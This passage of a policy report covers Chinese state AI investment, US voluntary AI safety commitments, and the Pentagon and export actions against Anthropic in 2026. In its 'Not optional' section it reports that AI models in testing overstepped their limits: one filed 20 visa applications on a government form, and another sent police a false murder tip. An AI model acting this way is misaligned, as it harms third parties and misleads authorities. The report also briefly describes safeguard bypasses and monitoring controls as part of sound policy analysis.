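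A 0.28 percent holding gives the state almost no votes. When DeepSeek first raised outside money, in June 2026, its founder Liang Wenfeng supplied about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan and kept control, according to Jiang (2026), *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The state's semiconductor fund did not lead the round, although some had expected it to, but powerful state-backed institutions were among the outside investors, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Beijing has other ways to influence DeepSeek, including export rules and its power over foreign deals, which it used against the AI company Manus.

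Smaller companies have less freedom to choose their investors. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the money committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021, according to *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). Wang explains that foreign investors withdrew as relations with the United States worsened, while Beijing's own crackdown on technology companies in 2021 hurt private Chinese funding. State money is partly replacing that lost investment.

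A company that takes local government money often has to spend some of it in the city or province that provided it, for example on a new office or factory. It may also have to sign a redemption clause, which requires it to buy back the investor's shares with interest if it misses a target for revenue or a stock market listing. Wang finds these clauses in more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals, and in about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. Founders who cannot pay may end up on a national blacklist of debtors.

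The terms of state investment weaken the claim that the state can plan over decades. Government guidance funds are supposed to wait 15 to 20 years for results. But local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave, and the private firms that manage much of the state's money want to sell their shares quickly. By the time the money reaches a company, Wang writes, the investors may expect a return within three to five years.

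Computing support comes with fewer financial conditions. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes a national network meant to pool computing power from public and private data centers, and vouchers that help companies pay for access to AI chips. The government also wants companies to use Chinese chips and software, because US export controls have cut off the best foreign ones. Switching to Chinese products can slow a developer down. In mid-2025 RAND counted fewer than ten models trained on hardware from Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier.

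Cities including Shanghai and Shenzhen have set up pilot zones that offer companies industrial parks, research support and a place to try new products. State laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Lab do research and train people whom companies can later hire. Under the five-year plan, companies can take on more national research projects and have more say over the methods and the spending. They also get access to public data and a chance to sell to the government. Companies whose public AI services could influence opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, whether or not they take state money.

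### What the support has achieved

RAND found in June 2025 that private companies were responsible for most of the growth in Chinese AI. It also found that state support had made the industry more competitive, and expected that support to speed up progress, mainly through research, training, cheap computing and help with applications. But it found waste too, especially in how the government allocated AI chips to companies. RAND predicted that China would remain at least a close second to the United States.

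Wang's 2026 assessment describes both more waste and more success. Officials and companies proposed over 500 data center projects in 2023 and 2024. Many of the finished centers have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical. The resulting price war cut the cost of using a model through a developer's online service by more than 90 percent, and companies and consumers then used far more AI. In February 2026 Chinese models overtook American ones on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Wang concludes that the system is a poor way to earn a return on investment but a "remarkably effective" way to industrialize a technology.

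Other work supports the second half of that judgment. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the congressional commission that once proposed an AI Manhattan Project, Luong (2026) argues that publishing models openly attracts users whose work helps improve the models, which attracts still more users. Developers had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March. Chan (2026), in *China is running multiple AI races*, thinks Chinese companies are competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, so comparing the most advanced models would miss much of what they are doing.

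It is much harder to tell how much of this the state caused. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, about 17 months before it took any outside investment, so state shareholders cannot explain its breakthrough. Its engineers may still have benefited from public universities and research. State spending is also smaller than China's reputation suggests. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* reports an estimate that guidance funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Private investors in the United States put $285.9 billion into AI in 2025 alone.

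### Ministries and provinces with their own aims

Many Western specialists think the Chinese system is less unified than its documents suggest. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the 2023 rules gave the job of promoting AI to ministries other than the internet regulator, whose main concern is online content. Sheehan sees rivalry even in who runs the conferences, since the regulator has long run the World Internet Conference while Shanghai's government leads the AI conference where Xi spoke. Officials and companies also quote Xi to support whatever they already wanted, and "controllable" is vague enough to support many different projects.

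The provinces are harder to coordinate. The government's Eastern Data, Western Computing plan was meant to send heavy computing work to western provinces with cheap power, but Wang found that many of the new data center projects were elsewhere. After the industry ministry endorsed humanoid robots in November 2023, provinces and cities rushed to create their own robot funds, and within two years more than 150 manufacturers had entered the market. TechRadar reports that Xi has warned provincial governments against reckless spending on AI.

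One reply is that Beijing can correct the provinces when it needs to. The NDRC has tightened approvals for data centers and told local governments to avoid copying each other. This reply is not very convincing so far, since Wang finds that the wider campaign against excessive competition has achieved little.

A better reply is that the rivalry is useful. About 500 electric-car ventures appeared in China between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 later closed. The survivors learned to make cars so cheaply that one of them, BYD, sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla in 2025. Thierer describes markets finding good companies in a similar way, but in China taxpayers bear more of the losses, and many local governments are already deep in debt.

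Rivalry between provinces can help promote an industry, but preventing severe accidents requires more unity. If a hundred robot companies fail, their investors lose money, but other companies learn what does not work. If one province is lenient with a local AI company and that company's model helps someone attack a power grid, the damage could spread well beyond the province.

### Which goal comes first

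Beijing could be steering toward economic growth and wide use of AI, toward political control, or toward safety from severe accidents. Official documents give growth and adoption the most space and the clearest targets. The five-year plan calls economic development the "central task." In AI Plus, security is the last of eight supporting measures. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reports that when Xi led the session, on AI, in April 2025, he discussed risks only after covering research, industry, government support and education.

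The Chinese government wants growth only if the Party keeps political control. The first principle in the five-year plan is the Party's overall leadership, and the first duty of AI providers in the 2023 rules is to uphold "Core Socialist Values," which includes blocking content that incites people to overturn the socialist system. Neither document lets officials accept a weaker Party in exchange for faster growth. For now, growth and political control rarely conflict. Webster thinks officials already watch the Chinese internet closely enough not to fear dissidents using open models, and that a serious cyberattack would be more likely to turn them against open release.

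Safety from severe accidents ranks lowest, but it has become a higher priority than it was. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert responses to Xi's July speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech was his first known warning about loss of control specific to AI. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group notes that safety used to come last in leaders' remarks. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing before release.

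Xi's words are weak evidence of what officials will do about accidents. Sheehan explains that in the 2010s, "controllable" mostly meant that the state should control the technology. China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with harmful content. In the five-year plan, the government promises to manage AI risks throughout a system's life but sets no deadline or measurable target.

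Fast adoption could also threaten the stability the Party wants. Transformer's *How China’s AI diffusion plan could backfire* warns that AI Plus might succeed too quickly for the government to manage the social disruption, and reports that policymakers in key departments already see the problem. Under AI Plus, officials are to assess the risks to employment and direct innovation toward fields that create jobs, but the plan sets no limit on how quickly companies may replace workers.

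## Have voluntary agreements changed what American companies do?

Unlike China, the United States does not require any AI service to pass a security assessment, so since 2023 Washington has mostly asked companies for promises, in four rounds under two presidents. Companies face no fine for breaking them. A company may still keep a promise because it is easy to keep, or because refusing might provoke officials into harsher measures.

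| Agreement | What companies promise | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Eight pledges on testing, security and public reporting | Nobody | Nothing |
| CAISI testing agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Government access to models before and after release | CAISI tests the models | No announced penalty |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Up to 30 days of early access, for developers that opt in | The National Security Agency and other agencies | Nothing |
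| The Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | An auditor that the company hires | No stated penalty |

### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023 the Biden White House persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to sign eight commitments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple a year later. The companies promised, among other things, to let outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming), to share information about risks, to guard unreleased model weights against theft, and to report publicly what their models could and could not do. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

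In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues checked how far the 16 signatories had kept their commitments. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average, 17 percent, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on it.

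A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their defenses against theft, and they had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments. Some of the zeros also went to companies that barely train models of their own. The high scores are hard to interpret too, because OpenAI might have done most of the same things without signing anything. The six best performers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group concerned with safety, so the scores may simply reflect which companies already cared about it. Wang and colleagues fault the pledge's design because the White House set up no way to monitor what the companies did or to tell the public about it.

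Five of the six companies that signed the Accord in 2026 had also signed in 2023. The exception is xAI.

### Testing agreements

CAISI's agreements at least let officials examine the companies' models. The office, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026.

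By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers often provide a version with its safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see what the model could do for someone who got around them. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

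The company decides what to do with the test results. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the benefits but gives no examples. OpenAI described one in September 2025, after CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker could have used the flaws to take control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day. Government testing clearly made that product safer, but OpenAI had a strong reason to fix flaws that endangered its own customers. A harder test would be whether a company follows a recommendation that costs it several months of sales.

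### Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order that Trump signed on June 2, built a more elaborate process around the same idea. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model." Developers can ask whether a model they are still building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other outsider gets it. The developer and the officials then choose a group of "trusted partners" to receive it next, so that those organizations can strengthen their defenses.

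Officials cannot use this part of the order to require a license or any other clearance for new models, so a developer that never submits a model breaks no rule. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) points out that binding rules would have to come from Congress.

The benchmarks also cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify for review under the order, although CAISI might still test it. Because the threshold is secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model crosses it, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

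The administration finished its review framework by the start of August, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta did not see the details until officials briefed them on August 4, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the public still could not read the framework more than a month later. A smaller developer that missed the briefing would have had to decide whether to volunteer without seeing a description of the process.

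The large companies welcomed the order anyway. Altman said it "gets the balance right," and Google and Anthropic also praised it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the AI safety group Future of Life Institute, called it a step in the right direction but said the government needed the power to block dangerous releases.

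### The delay of GPT-5.6

Within a month of the order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On June 26 it released the model to only about 20 partners that Washington had approved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). Officials commented on a list of customers that OpenAI sent them, but it was unclear how they decided which customers to approve, according to The Indian Express (*OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*). OpenAI then got permission to release the model to the public on July 9 (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*).

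The request almost certainly changed what OpenAI did. Telegraph India's *Sol searching* notes that, by OpenAI's own assessment, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 had not reached the "Cyber Critical" threshold in the company's safety rules. OpenAI also complained publicly about the restriction, saying such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

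It is much less clear that a voluntary agreement caused the delay. The framework did not exist yet, and OpenAI had just seen what the June export directive did to Anthropic. OpenAI said a limited release was the strongest path to wide availability within weeks. That is a sensible reason to agree to a request, but it depends on what the government might do if OpenAI refused. Ropes & Gray had warned that a voluntary framework with broad participation tends to become a standard that companies feel they must meet, and OpenAI was already following such a standard 24 days after Trump signed the order.

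The 13 days between the two releases also fell in a stage on which the order sets no time limit. Its 30-day limit applies to the government's own access, before trusted partners receive a model, so officials could in principle ask a developer to stay at the partner stage for months. It is hard to judge whether the wait made anyone safer without knowing what the partners repaired during it.

### What the Accord asks for

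The Accord of September 29 is about how companies supervise themselves. It has four "layers of controls and audits," which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and use. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
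2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

Large companies check their financial accounts in much the same way, with internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee. Unlike the Accord's checks, however, these are backed by law. A listed company must have its accounts audited, regulators oversee the auditors, and executives can go to prison for knowingly certifying false accounts.

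The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies had signed in 2023, and Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding." Mark Zuckerberg defended it as a significant step because the leaders of every major American lab had committed to several layers of audits and reviews, and he called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. The text also says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Supporters can fairly point out that a stronger federal rule was not on offer, since Warner's bill stalled in the Senate on the day of the signing.

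Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the deal more critically, as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves." The wording on audits supports the objection of Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, that the companies define their own oversight. An auditor is to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended," but the company decides what it intends, so a weak monitoring system would pass if it worked as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not name a common auditor or testing method. The signatories will settle standards at meetings among themselves.

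AI executives proposed shared standards to G7 leaders in the summer. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting on two conditions, neither of which the Accord meets: that government and civil society help write the standards, and that the standards be enforceable.

### A test from foreign investment law

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American companies and can impose conditions on companies to protect national security. By law, those conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A former CFIUS official applied that standard to the Accord in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* and found that the Accord's text leaves others to create what is needed to meet the standard.

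The official's main complaint about effectiveness is that the Accord does nothing to weaken the companies' commercial reasons to keep testing more capable systems. The Accord also says that the signatories "believe each company should" adopt the four layers. Government lawyers would strike both "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody can prove that a company has violated a commitment worded that way. The Accord uses "will" only where the companies agree to keep meeting about standards. It does end by stating that each company is committed to the controls and audits, so this criticism of its wording is a little too harsh, but even that commitment had no date attached for the first two months.

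The Accord became easier to verify on December 3, when the Super Intelligence Force met the signatories, with SpaceX now representing xAI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each company agreed to do:

- By December 31, 2026: form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for the technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027: have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and "aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

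Outsiders will be able to tell on January 1 whether Meta has announced an auditor, but not whether the auditor is any good or what it found, because the four layers include no report to the public or the government. The companies also set no date for an auditor to finish its work. Anthropic and OpenAI had already let outside evaluators in, so the other four companies have more to change by the December deadline. The board review may matter least at the companies with a controlling owner. Musk can elect most of SpaceX's directors, and a committee whose members owe him their seats might hesitate to delay a Grok model.

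Monitoring depends on the task force continuing to call such meetings, and there is no enforcement. A company that misses the Accord's deadlines faces, at worst, a conversation with the Director of National Intelligence. By contrast, CFIUS announced a $60 million penalty in 2024 against T-Mobile for breaking one of its security agreements.

### "Not optional"

Ten days after the signing, officials began to treat the companies' promises as requirements. Anthropic had discovered in late September that its models had misused outside websites during testing. One had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public form, 19 of them in August, though none went further. Another had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip on July 18 about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the State Department on October 8, and on October 9 the Super Intelligence Force declared that all AI companies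 must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm.

The statement called this process "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). It cited the president's "memorandum of understanding" with the companies, apparently meaning the Accord, although none of the four layers mentions reporting incidents to the government. The officials named no penalty and no law that would let them impose one. A company that wants good relations with the White House will probably comply, but one that has already lost them, or has a very embarrassing incident to hide, would have less reason to.

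Anthropic changed its testing by restricting some kinds of internet access for models in training, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The Accord's first layer calls for this sort of control, and Anthropic introduced it within two weeks of the signing. But Anthropic said it acted because of the incidents, and it would have had strong reasons to do so without the Accord. Police called the company's delay in detecting and reporting the fake murder tip "unacceptable," according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026).

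### Could the Federal Trade Commission punish a broken pledge?

A voluntary promise can have legal force once a company makes it in public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, which can include claiming to do something they do not do. Suppose a developer advertised that independent auditors checked its models, and a bank chose the product partly for that reason. If no audit had taken place, the FTC could argue under existing law that the developer had misled the bank, even though the pledge was voluntary.

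The FTC would have to prove that the company made a definite claim, that the claim was misleading, and that it mattered to customers. "We believe each company should" is barely a claim. The dates from December would support a much stronger case, because whether a company hired an auditor can be verified. This standard gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, although Wang and colleagues recommend the opposite.

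Even a successful case might cost the company little at first. The FTC usually orders the company to stop the deception, and fines generally follow only if the company later breaks that order. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the agency's quickest way to recover customers' money in court. The process can be slow. The FTC accused Facebook in 2011 of breaking its privacy promises, and the company settled without a fine. It paid $5 billion in 2019, after the agency found that it had violated the settlement. Frontier developers went from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra in less than half of those eight years.

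The FTC has nonetheless begun to investigate. In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirmed. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also plans to question senior executives under oath. Companies cannot ignore these demands, unlike requests under the June order, so officials may learn more about past incidents from the investigation than from the Accord.

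The investigation may have little to do with broken pledges, though, because the investigators are asking whether the companies took reasonable precautions. The FTC can call a practice unfair even if the company never promised anything. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when an agent they instruct in a cybersecurity test ends up hacking someone. He is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so he helps negotiate the promises that the FTC might have to enforce.

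States can bring similar cases, and many of their consumer laws allow fines for a first offense. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the day before the subpoenas became public. Their suit also concerns consumer protection, but mainly the safety of young ChatGPT users.

### What would show that the Accord works

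If all six companies meet the deadlines, that will show only that they have hired people and held meetings. Better evidence would be a company making a decision against its commercial interests, such as a board committee delaying a release until the developer fixed controls that an auditor had found inadequate. OpenAI's safety committee had asked for delays before the Accord existed, so a first delay at Meta, Google or SpaceX would be more informative than another at OpenAI.

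The time between an incident and its disclosure is another useful measure. Anthropic took more than two months to discover the false police tip, then more than a week to report it. If the Accord's monitoring works, companies should find such incidents within days, and before the victims do. The number of reported incidents is a poor measure in the short run because better monitoring will uncover more of them.

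Comparing the signatories with Microsoft and Amazon can help show whether the Accord changed what companies do. If Microsoft and Amazon hire outside auditors and set up similar committees at about the same pace, then customers, insurers or fear of regulation probably explain the change better than the Accord does. If only the signatories act, the Accord explains more of the change.

These comparisons are possible only if the companies publish enough information. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories of a voluntary pledge report after six months what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. For the Accord, that report would be due at the end of March 2027. The report should name the auditor, describe what the auditor could see, and list the problems that remained open. The signatories could agree to this at one of their regular meetings without waiting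 for Congress.

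## What happened when Washington used compulsion

A company can ignore the Accord or the June testing order without breaking any law. Twice in 2026 the Trump administration used compulsion instead, both times against Anthropic. The Pentagon tried to make the company drop two limits on military use of Claude, and cut it off when it refused. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two new Claude models, and by that night nobody could use them.

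### The two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The military could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human decision.

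That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons by itself. He thought surveillance law was out of date because AI can be used to watch Americans in ways that legislators had not considered, so a promise to obey existing law did not reassure him.

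Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to a supplier having a veto over the military. According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, it was a bad proposal, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a software company's approval. But Michael has also described the limits as broader than they were. In November he told CNBC that Anthropic prohibited weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin found that only two restrictions were still in dispute when the talks collapsed.

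Anthropic could not enforce its terms once it had delivered a model. It cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or switch a deployed model off, and the military tests each new version before using it. But before delivery, Anthropic can train a model to refuse certain tasks, and this ability became important in court.

### From an ultimatum to a ban

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. It is hard to believe both threats, because the government would not force a company to provide a product that endangers national security.

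Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have covered a firm that sold food to the Army and used Claude for its accounts.

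The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began removing Claude within days of the order, and contractors looked for replacements. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the ban, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Yet on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

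### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. Lin stopped the government's actions temporarily on March 26 and permanently on August 27. She ruled that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused section 3252. That law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a military system, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

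The government's only justification was a four-page memo by Michael, which suggested that Anthropic might have a hidden way into deployed models. The government later dropped that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) by two votes to one on September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion. FASCSA applies to "any person," not only an adversary, who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority considered training Claude to refuse tasks to be manipulation, whatever the reason. The judges said they had "no reason to doubt"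 Anthropic's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that Congress had written FASCSA to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

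| Government action | What it prohibited | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to agencies | All federal use of Anthropic's products | Judge Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's announcement | Any business between Anthropic and military contractors | Judge Lin blocked it, and the government conceded it had no legal basis |
| Section 3252 designation | Supplying Claude for national security systems | Judge Lin struck it down |
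| FASCSA designation | Use of Claude by the Pentagon, and by contractors in their Pentagon work | In force |

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the administration opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The full court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive.

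The majority is right that the Pentagon needs software that will work when a commander uses it, but the Pentagon could meet that need by buying a different model. Everyone agreed it could do so, and Anthropic had offered to help with the switch. It is harder to decide whether contractors should also have to stop using Claude in their military work. If a contractor built Claude into a targeting system, the risk of a refusal would be the same as if the Pentagon had bought it directly, but the risk would be trivial if an engineer used Claude to draft a report.

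### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Its contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions, according to a July statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits look at least as strict as the ones that got Anthropic banned.

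OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits differ in who interprets them. The contract language OpenAI published after the deal lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, and its limit on weapons applies where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI therefore relied largely on rules the government already had, while Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even where the law was silent. OpenAI's terms give less protection than Anthropic's would have against a surveillance program that government lawyers consider legal. On the day of the ban, Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater," though he was judging a rival.

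Hegseth had instructed officials in January to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Those companies probably accepted some version of the clause.

### Did the Pentagon steer?

The Pentagon knew Claude well, because it had tested the models and used them for over a year. Hegseth still acted on a memo whose main technical claim the government could not defend. The dispute concerned possible future uses, so there was no time pressure, and Lin found no emergency that justified skipping a hearing.

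The threats had more effect on others than on Anthropic. Agencies and contractors moved away from Claude, and rival companies signed deals. Anthropic kept its two limits and went public in November while the FASCSA ban was in force. The Pentagon also had trouble doing without Claude. It used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited by Freedom Bunker. By November, Michael said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities."

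Officials did state a legitimate public goal, that elected leaders rather than companies should decide how the military fights. The Pentagon could have pursued that goal by ending the contract. The attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor went much further than the goal required, which supports Lin's finding that officials wanted to make an example of the company.

### The export directive of June 12

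Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Fable was a limited version of Mythos for the general public, while access to Mythos stayed restricted. Anthropic had finished testing Fable with the government and received approval to deploy it, according to an Axios source cited by Demir (2026).

At 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models. According to the same source, they mentioned a national security threat but gave no details. By 5:30 p.m. the Commerce Department had sent a letter restricting who could use the models and where. Anthropic told customers that the letter ordered it to suspend access for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, and that it had to disable both models for everyone as a result (MeriTalk).

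The most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. Its regulations also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export").

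These rules probably do not cover people who only type questions into a model. Such users never receive its weights, and since 2009 the department has generally advised companies that providing computing over the internet is a service, not an export. The controls ended before any court ruled on this. Anthropic would have had trouble getting a ruling anyway, because Congress exempted export controls from the law that companies normally use to challenge an agency's decisions. The company would probably have needed a constitutional argument.

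The order applied to foreigners, but it shut out Americans too because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A website can estimate a user's location from an internet address, but not the user's citizenship. Businesses had also built Fable into their own products, so Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of its customers' customers. Read literally, the order also covered the company's own foreign engineers. A person who deliberately violates export controls can go to prison for up to 20 years, so Anthropic had good reason not to guess who was foreign. It had only a few hours' notice, and might have built a system to check passports if it had been given a few months.

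### Why the government reversed itself

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow weakness, and that applying the same standard to its competitors would stop nearly all new releases. The government's worry was reasonable in principle. If the public could unlock Mythos's abilities through Fable, criminals might attack many systems before anyone could repair them, and waiting for a full investigation would have been dangerous.

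But if the weakness was that serious, a rule based on nationality was a strange response, because an American criminal could have exploited the weakness as easily as a foreign one. The directive allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, and it protected the public from domestic misuse only because the company could not identify which users were American.

The government lifted the controls around June 30, after the two sides worked out guardrails for the models, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. They also turned to a shared method for judging how serious such flaws are, according to FGS Global's newsletter. The talks may have made Fable safer, though it is unclear by how much. They could have taken place before June 9, since the government already had the model by then.

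The directive worked faster and won better compliance than anything else Washington did to an AI company in 2026. Officials made the company withdraw two models within hours, three days after their launch. They were much less successful at learning what they needed to know in time. Either the tests before release had missed the weakness, or officials had changed their minds about how much it mattered. Officials said the goal was national security, but without details, outsiders could not judge whether the order served it.

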